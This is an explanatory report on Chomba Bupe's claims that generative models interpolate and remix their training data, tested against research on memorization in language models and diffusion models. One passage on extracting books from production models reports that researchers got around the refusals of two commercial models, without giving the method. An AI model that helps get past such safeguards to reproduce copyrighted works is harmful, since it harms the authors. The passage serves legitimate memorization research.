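# Chomba Bupe on generative AI, memorization of training data and copyright

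## Who Chomba Bupe is and what the posts claim

Chomba Bupe is a technology entrepreneur who writes about machine learning on the social network X, where the profile reads "Tech entrepreneur | machine intelligence". In threads posted there since February 2024, Bupe has argued that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures or video on request, is less than it appears. Bupe says these systems fit curves to the material their developers feed them and then recombine it, and that the developers took that material without asking the people who made it. A legal fight over this practice was already under way. Seven weeks before Bupe wrote about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the models behind ChatGPT had memorized its articles.

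Before these threads, Bupe wrote *Unsolved Problems in Machine Learning*, an undated Quora answer that the website Data Science Central republished. In it, Bupe recalls setting out to build a machine that "sees" and then cutting the project down to a small niche after realizing how difficult vision was. Bupe argues that researchers mostly solve simplified versions of hard problems. For instance, a program that draws a flat box around an object in a picture has not recovered the object's position in three dimensions. In the later threads, Bupe is similarly suspicious of generative models.

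The record is limited for such a broad argument. The surviving threads date from February 2024 to January 2026, and most survive only as opening posts. Only one of the opening posts, from the Sora thread of 15 February 2024, raises consent. Others set out the curve-fitting argument or describe image generators as blending pixels. The posts are enough to reconstruct how Bupe thinks the models work, but they provide much less evidence of what Bupe would want the companies or the courts to do.

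The posts mix three claims that need different evidence. The first is that generative models only interpolate, meaning that they estimate values between known data points and do not go beyond them. The second is that image and video generators remix the content of their training data, and the third is that companies used this content without consent. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, divides the production of a generative system into eight stages, and the three claims concern different stages. The consent claim concerns the collection of works into a dataset, the interpolation claim concerns what training does with that dataset, and the remixing claim concerns what the system produces when a user types a request.

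None of the claims implies another. A company could scrape the web without permission and train a model that rarely copies any single work. It could also license everything and still have a model that outputs copies, since, as Cooper and Grimmelmann observe, every large generative model memorizes some of its training data.

### Training, parameters and memorization

Training starts from a very large set of examples, such as passages of text or captioned pictures. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs share statistical properties with the examples. In the standard description, each cat photograph in the data is one draw from a hypothetical space of possible cat photographs, and the training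 algorithm is meant to learn the distribution they are drawn from.

To run a language model, a program first breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a function *f*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for all the parameters, that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A separate sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the sequence, and the function runs again. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably rate "time" as the most likely next token. If the parameters make one particular continuation likely at every step, this loop can reproduce a long passage of someone's article.

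This report uses Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means. *Regurgitation* occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* is regurgitation that the user deliberately caused. Both are evidence of memorization, but a model may also have memorized material that nobody has yet gotten it to output. Researchers mostly measure memorization by attempting extraction, so their counts can miss some of it.

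The New York Times complaint gives an example of "near-exact" copying. Given the beginning of an investigation into New York City's taxi trade, GPT-4 continued with several paragraphs of the published article. Long stretches match word for word, but the copy has "its yellow cabs" where the newspaper printed "its signature yellow cabs". It also omits two sentences, one on how Mayor Bill de Blasio continued earlier mayors' policies and one on the more than $855 million the city made from taxi medallion sales and taxes.

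Whether the copying happens in the model or in the prompt is disputed. The newspaper's prompts contained between a sentence and several paragraphs of each article, so the hundreds of words that followed had to come from the model's parameters. This is why Cooper and Grimmelmann say memorization happens in training and treat regurgitation as its symptom. OpenAI called the prompts a misuse of the product, and the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by saying that one could also find the day's lead article on a toothpick, given a sufficiently exact way of measuring it and translating the result. The comparison fails because, with the toothpick, all the information in the article has to come from the instructions for measuring.

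Their account also bears on the word "remix", which Bupe's argument relies on heavily. An image model's parameters can encode concepts (a cat as a furry, four-legged animal with a tail), styles such as photorealism, and media such as oil paint. A generator can recombine these into a picture unlike anything in its training data, or into a particular training picture. The second is possible because a detailed enough set of patterns describes any picture perfectly. "Remixing" in the loose sense covers both results, but only the second is memorization.

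In one example of memorization, researchers at Google DeepMind typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion and got back a photograph of Lotz from its training set, grainier and slightly shifted but plainly the same. By contrast, a user of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford and received recognisable pictures of the character in a scene that no training image showed. That counts as generalization under the technical definition, though a film studio might still object on copyright grounds.

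### The Sora thread of 15 February 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora to the public on 15 February 2024, through sample clips generated from written prompts. Bupe responded the same day with a thread that pointed to interpolation, disocclusion and compression artifacts in the footage. Bupe inferred from these that Sora was remixing content from its training data, and asked what OpenAI had trained the model on and whether anyone had consented.

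All three terms come from video engineering. Interpolation there usually means making new frames between existing ones, for example to turn jerky footage into smooth slow motion. *High-Resolution Frame Interpolation with Patch-Based Cascaded Diffusion* explains that many methods estimate how each part of the picture moves between two nearby frames and then shift the pixels part of the way. Where the motion estimate is wrong, the new frame shows smears or doubled edges.

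Disocclusion happens when an object moves aside and uncovers the background behind it. A program working from earlier frames has no pixels for the uncovered patch and must fill it with something plausible. A bad guess shows up as a warped or flickering region along the object's edge. Compression artifacts arise because common video formats keep files small by discarding fine detail and describing much of each frame as blocks of picture shifted from neighbouring frames. Heavy compression produces blocky patches, smeared texture and halos around sharp edges.

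In engineering, interpolation means filling the gap between two finished frames. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, one of the developers explains that Sora is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it one step at a time, and that it generates the whole video simultaneously. When the user supplies only a written prompt, Sora has no finished frames to work between. A clip may still have the soft, sliding look of interpolated footage, but that look does not identify the mechanism. Bupe may well have meant interpolation in the broader sense, in which a model fills gaps between its training examples. Artifacts in a clip can hardly settle that claim, which is about the mathematics of learning.

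Disocclusion errors, if anything, count slightly against verbatim copying. A camera records whatever is behind a passing car, so a clip copied whole from existing footage would show the uncovered background correctly. Errors there suggest that the program is generating the background itself. They are as compatible with recombining learned pieces of many videos as with any other imperfect way of generating a moving scene.

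Compression artifacts are weak evidence that a Sora clip copies a training video, although they look like the best clue because users don't request them in their prompts. They are evidence against the idea that Sora calculates its scenes from physical principles alone. But a model trained on compressed video learns the look of compression along with the look of cats and cars, and can reproduce it in scenes that nobody ever filmed. Artifacts should raise confidence that a clip is copied only to the extent that they are more likely in copied clips than in original ones. Because almost all video on the internet is compressed, they are about as likely in either.

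The artifacts may also have sources other than the training data. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators*, the technical report on Sora from the same month, describes a network that compresses raw video into a much smaller numerical representation, which the program then cuts into "patches" that serve as tokens. Detail lost in that compression can cause artifacts in the finished video. The sample clips people watched online had also gone through ordinary video compression, which can add artifacts too.

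So the artifacts are some evidence of the kind of data OpenAI used, but almost no evidence of whether a particular clip is a copy. Evidence of copying would have to pair a generated clip with a near-identical one from the training set, as was done with the Lotz photograph. Outsiders seldom have a commercial product's training set, and Cooper and Grimmelmann note that researchers without one fall back on proxies, which only approximate this comparison. Bupe's closing question about what OpenAI trained on is therefore the strongest part of the thread. It doesn't depend on the interpretation of the artifacts, and an answer would let other people check that interpretation.

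### What is known of Sora's training data

OpenAI's public statements give at best a partial answer. The technical report of February 2024 says Sora was inspired by large language models, which gained their general abilities by training on "internet-scale data". The *Sora System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the released product, opens its section on model data with the same comparison. The phrase literally describes language models. It suggests how much video OpenAI wanted, but it doesn't identify any film, channel or owner, and the amount of data has no bearing on whether OpenAI had permission to use it.

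After the release, the magazine Documentary reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed the model's training data. It added that sources pointed to YouTube, "perhaps illegally", and to video games. The sources are unnamed and the report is not a full list of the data, but it fits what Bupe suspected. YouTube footage in particular would explain the compressed look even if no clip were a copy.

Better evidence came with Sora 2, which OpenAI launched in autumn 2025 with an app for sharing its videos. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes a feed full of familiar characters, including Pikachu, Cartman from *South Park*, and Rick and Morty inside *Minecraft*, as well as a "pixel-perfect" scene from *The Simpsons* that does not exist. The *Simpsons* scene is the same kind of case as Darth Vader in Telford. If no such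 scene was ever broadcast, the clip as a whole cannot be a near-exact copy of one, so it is not memorization under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition.

A whole feed of accurate characters, however, is much harder to explain unless the training data held a good deal of *The Simpsons*. A single likeness might arise in other ways, and Cooper and Grimmelmann allow that a model could produce something close to Elsa, from the film *Frozen*, without any pictures of Elsa in its data. It is still unclear where the *Simpsons* pictures came from, since a model would learn the same faces from official episodes, fan uploads or recorded gameplay. Sora 2 is also a later model than the one Bupe wrote about, and OpenAI may have trained the two on different material.

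OpenAI then introduced a form of consent. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem*, the company at first let Sora users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out, but soon required owners to opt in. Many users complained. After the change, Sora refused a request for "Animal Crossing gameplay", which refers to the Nintendo game, and showed a message about guardrails.

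This consent covers only what the model outputs, while Bupe had asked about the work used to train it. A filter that blocks a prompt sits outside the model and does not change its parameters. An owner who declines to opt in can keep a character out of users' videos, but declining does not remove the owner's work from the training data.

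## Why Bupe calls generative models interpolators, and how much text they memorize

Most of Bupe's other threads are about what a model's parameters contain after training. Bupe says they contain a curve that fills the gaps between training examples, and denies that filling these gaps amounts to intelligence.

On 6 April 2024 Bupe argued that, with unlimited data and compute, algorithms reduce to lookup. If a table already holds the answer to every question, an algorithm only has to find the right row. On 24 April Bupe also used a lookup table to explain the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a large enough neural network can match any continuous function on a bounded range arbitrarily closely. Dividing the range from *a* to *b* into *k* bins, each of width (*b* − *a*)/*k*, and storing one output per bin gives a table that approximates the function as a staircase, with finer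 steps as *k* increases.

The picture is sound for a function of one input. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give a simple version of the theorem, in which one hidden layer of computing nodes can approximate, to any accuracy, a function on the range from 0 to 1 whose steepness never exceeds some number *M*. In Bupe's table, a function with this limit on steepness can change by at most *M*(*b* − *a*)/*k* within a bin. For *y* = *x*² between 0 and 2, where the slope never exceeds 4, 400 bins keep the error below about 0.02.

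As the number of inputs grows, the table becomes too large for any training set to fill or any computer to store. Ten bins for each of 100 inputs make 10<sup>100</sup> cells, and a picture or a page of text has many more than 100 inputs. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable network exists. Training has to find it, and according to the UBC notes, finding the best parameters is in general NP-hard even for a single node of a common type, so nobody has an efficient method that is guaranteed to work.

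On 7 May 2024 Bupe put the point differently, saying that the fitted curve stands in for the data. This describes a trained network better than the table does. Three numbers define a parabola, however many measurements it summarizes, so a curve can take up much less room than its data. It can also return values for inputs that the data never contained. How much of the original data can be recovered from the curve is therefore something to measure.

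Bupe extended the idea to IQ tests on 4 February 2025, treating a model's success on them as lookup. That may well be right for a test whose questions, or close variants, circulate online. But a score alone doesn't show whether the model looked up its answers, so a fair check needs questions written after its training ended.

### Many curves through the same points

On 12 January 2026 Bupe observed that infinitely many functions fit the same points. Take (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The curve *y* = *x*² passes through all three, and so does

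*y* = *x*² + *c*·*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At *x* = 3 the product *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) equals 6, so the first curve gives 9 and the second gives 9 + 6*c*. With *c* = 1 that is 15, and with *c* = −1.5 it is 0. Nothing in the three points favours one answer over another.

The two curves can also differ inside the range. At *x* = 0.5 the first gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.375*c*. This difference is sixteen times smaller than at *x* = 3, but a large enough *c* makes it as large as you like. So interpolation also requires an assumption about the function, such as that it doesn't swing wildly between measurements. Bupe's observation is correct, but it applies to interpolation as well as extrapolation.

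In practice the architecture and the training method supply the assumption. A model that can only draw parabolas has to choose *c* = 0. A convolutional network, a design for images, is biased towards relating neighbouring pixels, while a transformer, the design behind most language models, is not. Such built-in assumptions may matter less than one would expect, since, as a commenter notes in the undated forum discussion *The Extrapolation Problem*, transformers compete with highly tuned convolutional networks on images. Training narrows the choice further because it adjusts the parameters in small steps from a random start, and developers often add a penalty on large parameters. In one result mentioned in the UBC notes, the limit on how well a network can fit pure noise depends on the size of its parameters and not explicitly on their number.

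The failure Bupe has in mind occurs when the assumption is a poor match for the function. The personal web page *Failure of neural networks out of training bounds* shows a small network that reproduces *y* = *x*² almost perfectly within its training range and goes wrong immediately outside it. The page adds that some simpler models, such as low-order polynomials, can do better outside the range, which is unsurprising here because a quadratic model has the right shape. A fitted curve can be accurate beyond its data, but a flexible one with the wrong built-in assumptions will often fail there.

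In statistics, "interpolation" has another meaning: fitting a model that passes exactly through every data point, including the noise. Textbooks used to warn that such models predict badly. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) discusses methods that interpolate noisy data and still generalize optimally as the data grows. One is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the stored examples closest to a new query and gives overwhelming weight to any exact match. This is about as close to lookup as a learning method gets, and it supports Bupe's claim of 6 April 2024 about unlimited data. It also means that a lookup method can generalize, so a model that resembles lookup won't necessarily fail on new cases.

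### The convex-hull objection

The main objection to Bupe's thesis rests on a stricter definition of interpolation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new input as interpolation only if it lies inside or on the boundary of the dataset's convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the hull is the interval from 0 to 2. A new photograph lies in the hull only if cross-fading training photographs could reproduce it pixel for pixel. Balestriero and colleagues argue from theory and experiment that this almost surely never happens in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. By their definition, a model that correctly labels a new photograph has extrapolated.

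*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains in an appendix that nearly all of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies close to its surface. The outermost 1 percent of a disc's radius holds about 2 percent of its area, but the same shell of a 100-dimensional ball holds 63 percent of the volume, and in 1,000 dimensions it holds practically all of it. A new point therefore tends to fall outside the hull of the old ones, even when it comes from the same source.

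*Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a feature space of only 64 dimensions. This result addresses an objection one might raise to measuring extrapolation in raw pixels, which is that a network first converts a picture into a shorter list of features. The paper describes the extrapolation as limited, because test pictures fall outside the hull but not arbitrarily far from it. Bupe could accept this and say that he had meant "near the data" from the start.

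The hull test is also too easy to pass. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that the test stops being informative once the dimensions outnumber the data points. Two points in a room span only a line segment, and a third point picked at random will almost never fall on it. A bad model faces the same new inputs as a good one, so both count as extrapolating, regardless of their answers. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that their own results cast doubt on this definition as an indicator of how well a model generalizes. The hull objection defeats the claim that generative models interpolate in the strict sense, but it doesn't settle whether they depend on close resemblance to their training data.

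### Can the looser thesis fail?

In the looser sense of interpolation, a model succeeds where a new problem resembles its training examples and fails where it doesn't. Similar views are common in the field. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep learning models as big parametric curves and lists difficulty with novelty among their limitations. But no result could count against the thesis if a critic can decide after each success that the problem must have resembled something in the training data. A test requires naming in advance a kind of problem that interpolation should not solve.

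Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) comes closer to doing this. Ord defines hyperpolation as estimating a function outside the subspace, or curved surface, on which the existing data lie. If all the temperature readings come from a road, estimating the temperature further down the road is extrapolation, and estimating it out in the fields is hyperpolation. Ord suggested that the lack of fundamental creativity in the AI systems of the time was closely connected to their limited ability to hyperpolate.

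New mathematics is a hard test for both versions. A system that proves a statement nobody had proved before can't have looked the proof up in its training data. Imitating the literature may even mislead the system if most published work assumes the statement is false.

Bupe could answer that such a proof combines techniques already in the data. Perhaps it does, but so do many human proofs. If recombination can settle questions that experts had left open, then the fact that a model only recombines is no longer a reason to deny that it is intelligent. Ord's version is harder to judge, because nobody has a way to check whether a proof lies outside the region of mathematical ideas that earlier work covered.

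In *The Extrapolation Problem*, a commenter brings up AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, without outside games. Bupe could also reply that a network trained this way might still interpolate, but among examples the system had produced. That reply would preserve the thesis but weaken Bupe's wider case, because the examples would no longer be other people's work.

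### How much text fits in the parameters

For text, researchers can measure how far the lookup picture holds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate two kinds of information in a trained model. Generalization is information about the process that produces the data, such as the rules of English. Unintended memorization is information about the particular dataset. With *X* for the dataset, Θ for a reference model of the process and Θ̂ for the trained model, they define it as

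mem<sub>U</sub> = H(*X* | Θ) − H(*X* | Θ, Θ̂),

where H is the number of bits still needed to write down *X*. In other words, they ask how much shorter a description of the data becomes when one has the trained model as well as the reference. This is Bupe's idea of a curve that stands in for the data, in a form that yields a number.

To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. As the dataset grew, the models memorized more, up to a limit. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average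 limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is one bit of capacity per 520 tokens. They put the training data at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. That is less than four bits per token, so the figure presumably refers to compressed text, in which case the plain text would be larger.

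The estimate extends a result from models of at most about 20 million parameters to one 400 times as large, and the number of bits per parameter isn't the same for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another family of transformers and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would give the same 8-billion-parameter model a capacity of 0.8 gigabytes. The maxima it reports are the most its models memorized in those runs, which isn't an upper limit for the architecture. On either figure, the model cannot be a lookup table for everything in its training data.

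A 3.6-gigabyte model could still hold the text of many books. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so at one byte per character the model could hold about 13,000 texts of that length if it stored nothing else. The ratio of the model's size to the dataset's size is therefore of little use to an author who wants to know whether the model memorized a particular novel.

When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models memorized until their capacity filled up and then began to learn reusable patterns, probably because a model with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them. When the training sets were large and the researchers had removed duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training set. Morris and colleagues conclude that a correct completion does not by itself prove memorization.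 For example, a model that can do arithmetic may give the right value of 2<sup>100</sup> without having stored it.

### Which books the models reproduce

Real training sets contain many copies of popular works, and the next sentence of a novel is much harder to calculate than the answer to a sum. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half at random and the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

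The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the probability is the product of 50 token probabilities. To reach it, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent.

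To check whether a model could simply be guessing well, the researchers also ran the test on Phi 4, a model trained without whole copyrighted books, and on books published after Meta had finished training its Llama models. Apart from famous quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices, nothing passed the threshold. In one of the later books, no unique passage had a probability above 10<sup>−13</sup> percent.

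By this test, most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages sampled from Books3, but the amount varied greatly between books. The following figures from Cooper and colleagues compare *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each percentage is the share of the book that lies in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

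| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

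All three models had both books in their training data. The two Llama models are similar in size, so size alone can't explain why the newer one memorized so much more of *Harry Potter*. Developers' training choices also matter, including how many duplicates they leave in the data. At the 0.1 percent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 to 6 percent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

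These figures are probably underestimates. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent when the researchers supplied 800 tokens of context instead of 50. They also gave the same model the first few characters of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. It produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Cooper and colleagues stress that this is an extreme case.

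Companies add safeguards against such copying to their commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. The researchers gave each model a short opening passage, asked it to continue the text, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the original.

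By this measure, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They also recovered more than 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent or less, and none of the four models passed the opening test for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because they used different settings for each model and mostly report the best single run. A refusal also doesn't show that the text is absent. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its low score may partly reflect the safeguard.

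Bupe's lookup picture thus describes Llama 3.1 70B well on *Harry Potter* and badly on *Sandman Slim*, although the model's parameters are the same for both. A single answer can also combine partial memorization with generalization. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a long continuation that reproduced no stretch of the book long enough to count. The continuation retold the scene in new sentences, with George R. R. Martin's characters and much of the plot.

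## Whether image generators blend their training pictures

Bupe also has an equation for how image generators mix their sources. In a thread of 31 May 2025, Bupe called diffusion models "stochastic gradient based pixel blending nothing more" and started from

S3 = S1 × M1 + S2 × M2,

where M1 and M2 are blending masks and S1 and S2 are presumably two source pictures. The opening post doesn't show how Bupe got from this equation to diffusion models.

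The equation describes ordinary picture editing. A mask holds one number for each pixel, and an editing program multiplies each picture by its mask and adds the results. If every number in both masks is 0.5, the result is a cross-fade, like a double exposure. If M1 is 1 on the left half and 0 on the right, and M2 is the reverse, the result is a collage in which each pixel comes from only one picture.

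The equation also covers pictures that nobody would call a blend. Let S1 be entirely black (0 at every pixel), S2 entirely white (1 at every pixel), and M1 equal to 1 − M2. Then S3 equals M2, so the right mask can produce any greyscale photograph. All the information in that photograph comes from the mask. We can therefore learn little about a generator from the equation until we know what sets the masks.

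### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe these models in a phrase much like Bupe's: "they are nothing more than image denoisers". During training, a program takes a clean picture *x*, draws random noise *ε* with a value for every pixel, and mixes the two:

*x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*.

The number *a* runs from 1, which leaves the picture clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives the noisy picture and predicts the noise, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error. A good prediction of the noise is as useful as a prediction of the clean picture, since subtracting the noise gives the picture.

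As with Sora, the program then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each step, often adding a little fresh noise between steps. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt, encoded as numbers.

Diffusion models do blend pictures, but with noise. The andrewkchan.dev tutorial *Diffusion Models* describes the first stage as blending random noise into the data, and *Iterative α-(de)Blending* (Heitz, Belcour and Chambon, 2023) derives a simple diffusion model from blending and its reversal. Neither procedure mixes two training pictures.

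"Stochastic gradient" is also a technical term, and Bupe could mean it in either of two senses. One is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters using a small random batch of examples at a time. The other is the score, the gradient followed during generation, which points from a noisy picture towards more probable ones.

### A perfect denoiser ends on copies

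*Perspectives on diffusion* (Dieleman, 2023) lists several equivalent ways of understanding diffusion models, including as estimators of expectations, or averages. If a network is trained to minimize squared error, its best guess for a noisy picture is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose the only possible pictures are the training pictures *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, all equally likely, and that the program simply adds noise of standard deviation *σ* to each pixel. The best denoiser is then

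*D*(*x*) = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>, with *w*<sub>i</sub> proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *x*<sub>i</sub>‖² / 2*σ*²),

where *x* is now the noisy picture, ‖*x* − *x*<sub>i</sub>‖ is its distance from training picture *i*, and the weights add up to 1. For two training pictures this is Bupe's equation, with masks that have the same value at every pixel.

Take two training pictures of one pixel each, with values 0 and 1, and a noisy value of 0.6. At *σ* = 1 the weights are proportional to exp(−0.18) and exp(−0.08), so the output is about 0.52, nearly an even blend. At *σ* = 0.3 it is about 0.75. At *σ* = 0.1 it is 0.99995, effectively a copy of the second picture.

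Generation runs from high noise to low, so a perfect denoiser blends training pictures at the start and copies one of them at the end. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that this process reinforces itself. As the developing picture gets closer to one training picture, that training picture gets more weight and influences the next step more strongly. A model that met its training objective perfectly could produce only its training pictures. Bupe's equation describes such a model's intermediate estimates well, but not its finished output, which is not a blend.

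Diffusion models also produce pictures that are not in their training data, so real networks must depart from the exact solution. Whether "blending" is a fair description depends on how they depart from it.

### Two networks with no picture in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained denoising networks on sets of 1 to 100,000 face photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They trained pairs of networks on sets of equal size with no picture in common, then started both networks in each pair from the same random noise.

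With up to 100 training pictures, each network produced a near-copy of a picture from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble pictures in either set.

This is hard to explain if each output is a blend of a few particular photographs. The networks had no training photographs in common, so their blends should have differed. They must have learned something that both sets of photographs shared, such as how the faces in this collection generally vary. They still needed a very large number of people's photographs to learn it, but replacing all of them with others made almost no difference to the result.

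Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found that the networks remove noise, in effect, by breaking the picture into wave-like patterns that follow its edges and fill its smooth areas, then keeping the strong patterns and shrinking the weak ones. In one test, they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, and the networks did much worse. The exact denoiser would have done equally well on both versions, because scrambling two pictures identically doesn't change the distance between them. The networks evidently rely on neighbouring pixels being related, which the exact denoiser doesn't use.

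This account may not apply to every image generator design. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports it for convolutional networks but finds that a transformer-based diffusion model does not appear to use the same kind of wave pattern.

### A mosaic of small patches

Kamb and Ganguli's theory of small convolutional networks comes closer to Bupe's account. Such a network estimates each pixel from a limited window around that pixel and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under those two restrictions. It takes the same kind of weighted average as before, but for each pixel it compares only the surrounding window with patches of the same size from anywhere in the training pictures. Distant parts of a generated picture can therefore be based on different training pictures.

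In the simplest example, the training set is one black picture and one white one. An unrestricted denoiser can produce only those two. A denoiser restricted to windows of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the window centred on it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by running it and a trained network from the same starting noise and comparing their outputs pixel by pixel. They had to fit one quantity to the networks, the size of the window at each stage. Across four datasets of small pictures, the median *r*², which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was between about 0.9 and 0.96. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of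 the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

For these models, "patchwork" is a better word than "blending". Kamb and Ganguli prove that in their theory each finished pixel takes exactly the value at the centre of one training patch. In Bupe's equation, the masks would then contain only zeros and ones, and they would combine a great many tiny patches instead of two pictures. This may also explain why Kadkhodaie's two networks could agree. Two sets of 100,000 faces will contain almost the same five-pixel patches of cheek and hair, so it hardly matters which set a patch comes from.

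The theory fits less closely for larger designs that add self-attention, as many diffusion models do. Self-attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For a network with self-attention, the median *r*² fell to about 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a denoiser that only copies. In most of these cases the network seemed to turn the theory's jumbled mosaic into a coherent object, for instance by separating a foreground figure from a smoothed background.

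Part of the process depends on statistics of the whole dataset rather than on scraps or particular pictures. Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, find that a simple Gaussian component dominates what trained models compute. This component depends only on the average picture and on how pixels vary together across the dataset. Wang and Vastola could replace the first 20 to 30 percent of the denoising steps with a formula based on it, without losing quality.

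### When copying sets in

Whether a network copies also depends on how long its developers train it. For *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale pictures of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels, and checked the outputs throughout training. They counted an output as memorized if, on average, its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

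The network began producing good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many pictures it trained on. It began copying later, after roughly 300 steps per training picture. At that rate, copying starts after about 300,000 steps with 1,000 pictures and about 3 million with 10,000. Between the first good faces and the first copies, the network produces good pictures that are not copies. Bonnaire and colleagues explain that copying comes later because networks learn smooth functions first, and the exact solution is very jagged at low noise.

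Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that at any given step all the networks had seen each of their pictures the same number of times. Larger sets still delayed the copying, which rules out the explanation that a network only needs to see each picture a certain number of times to copy it.

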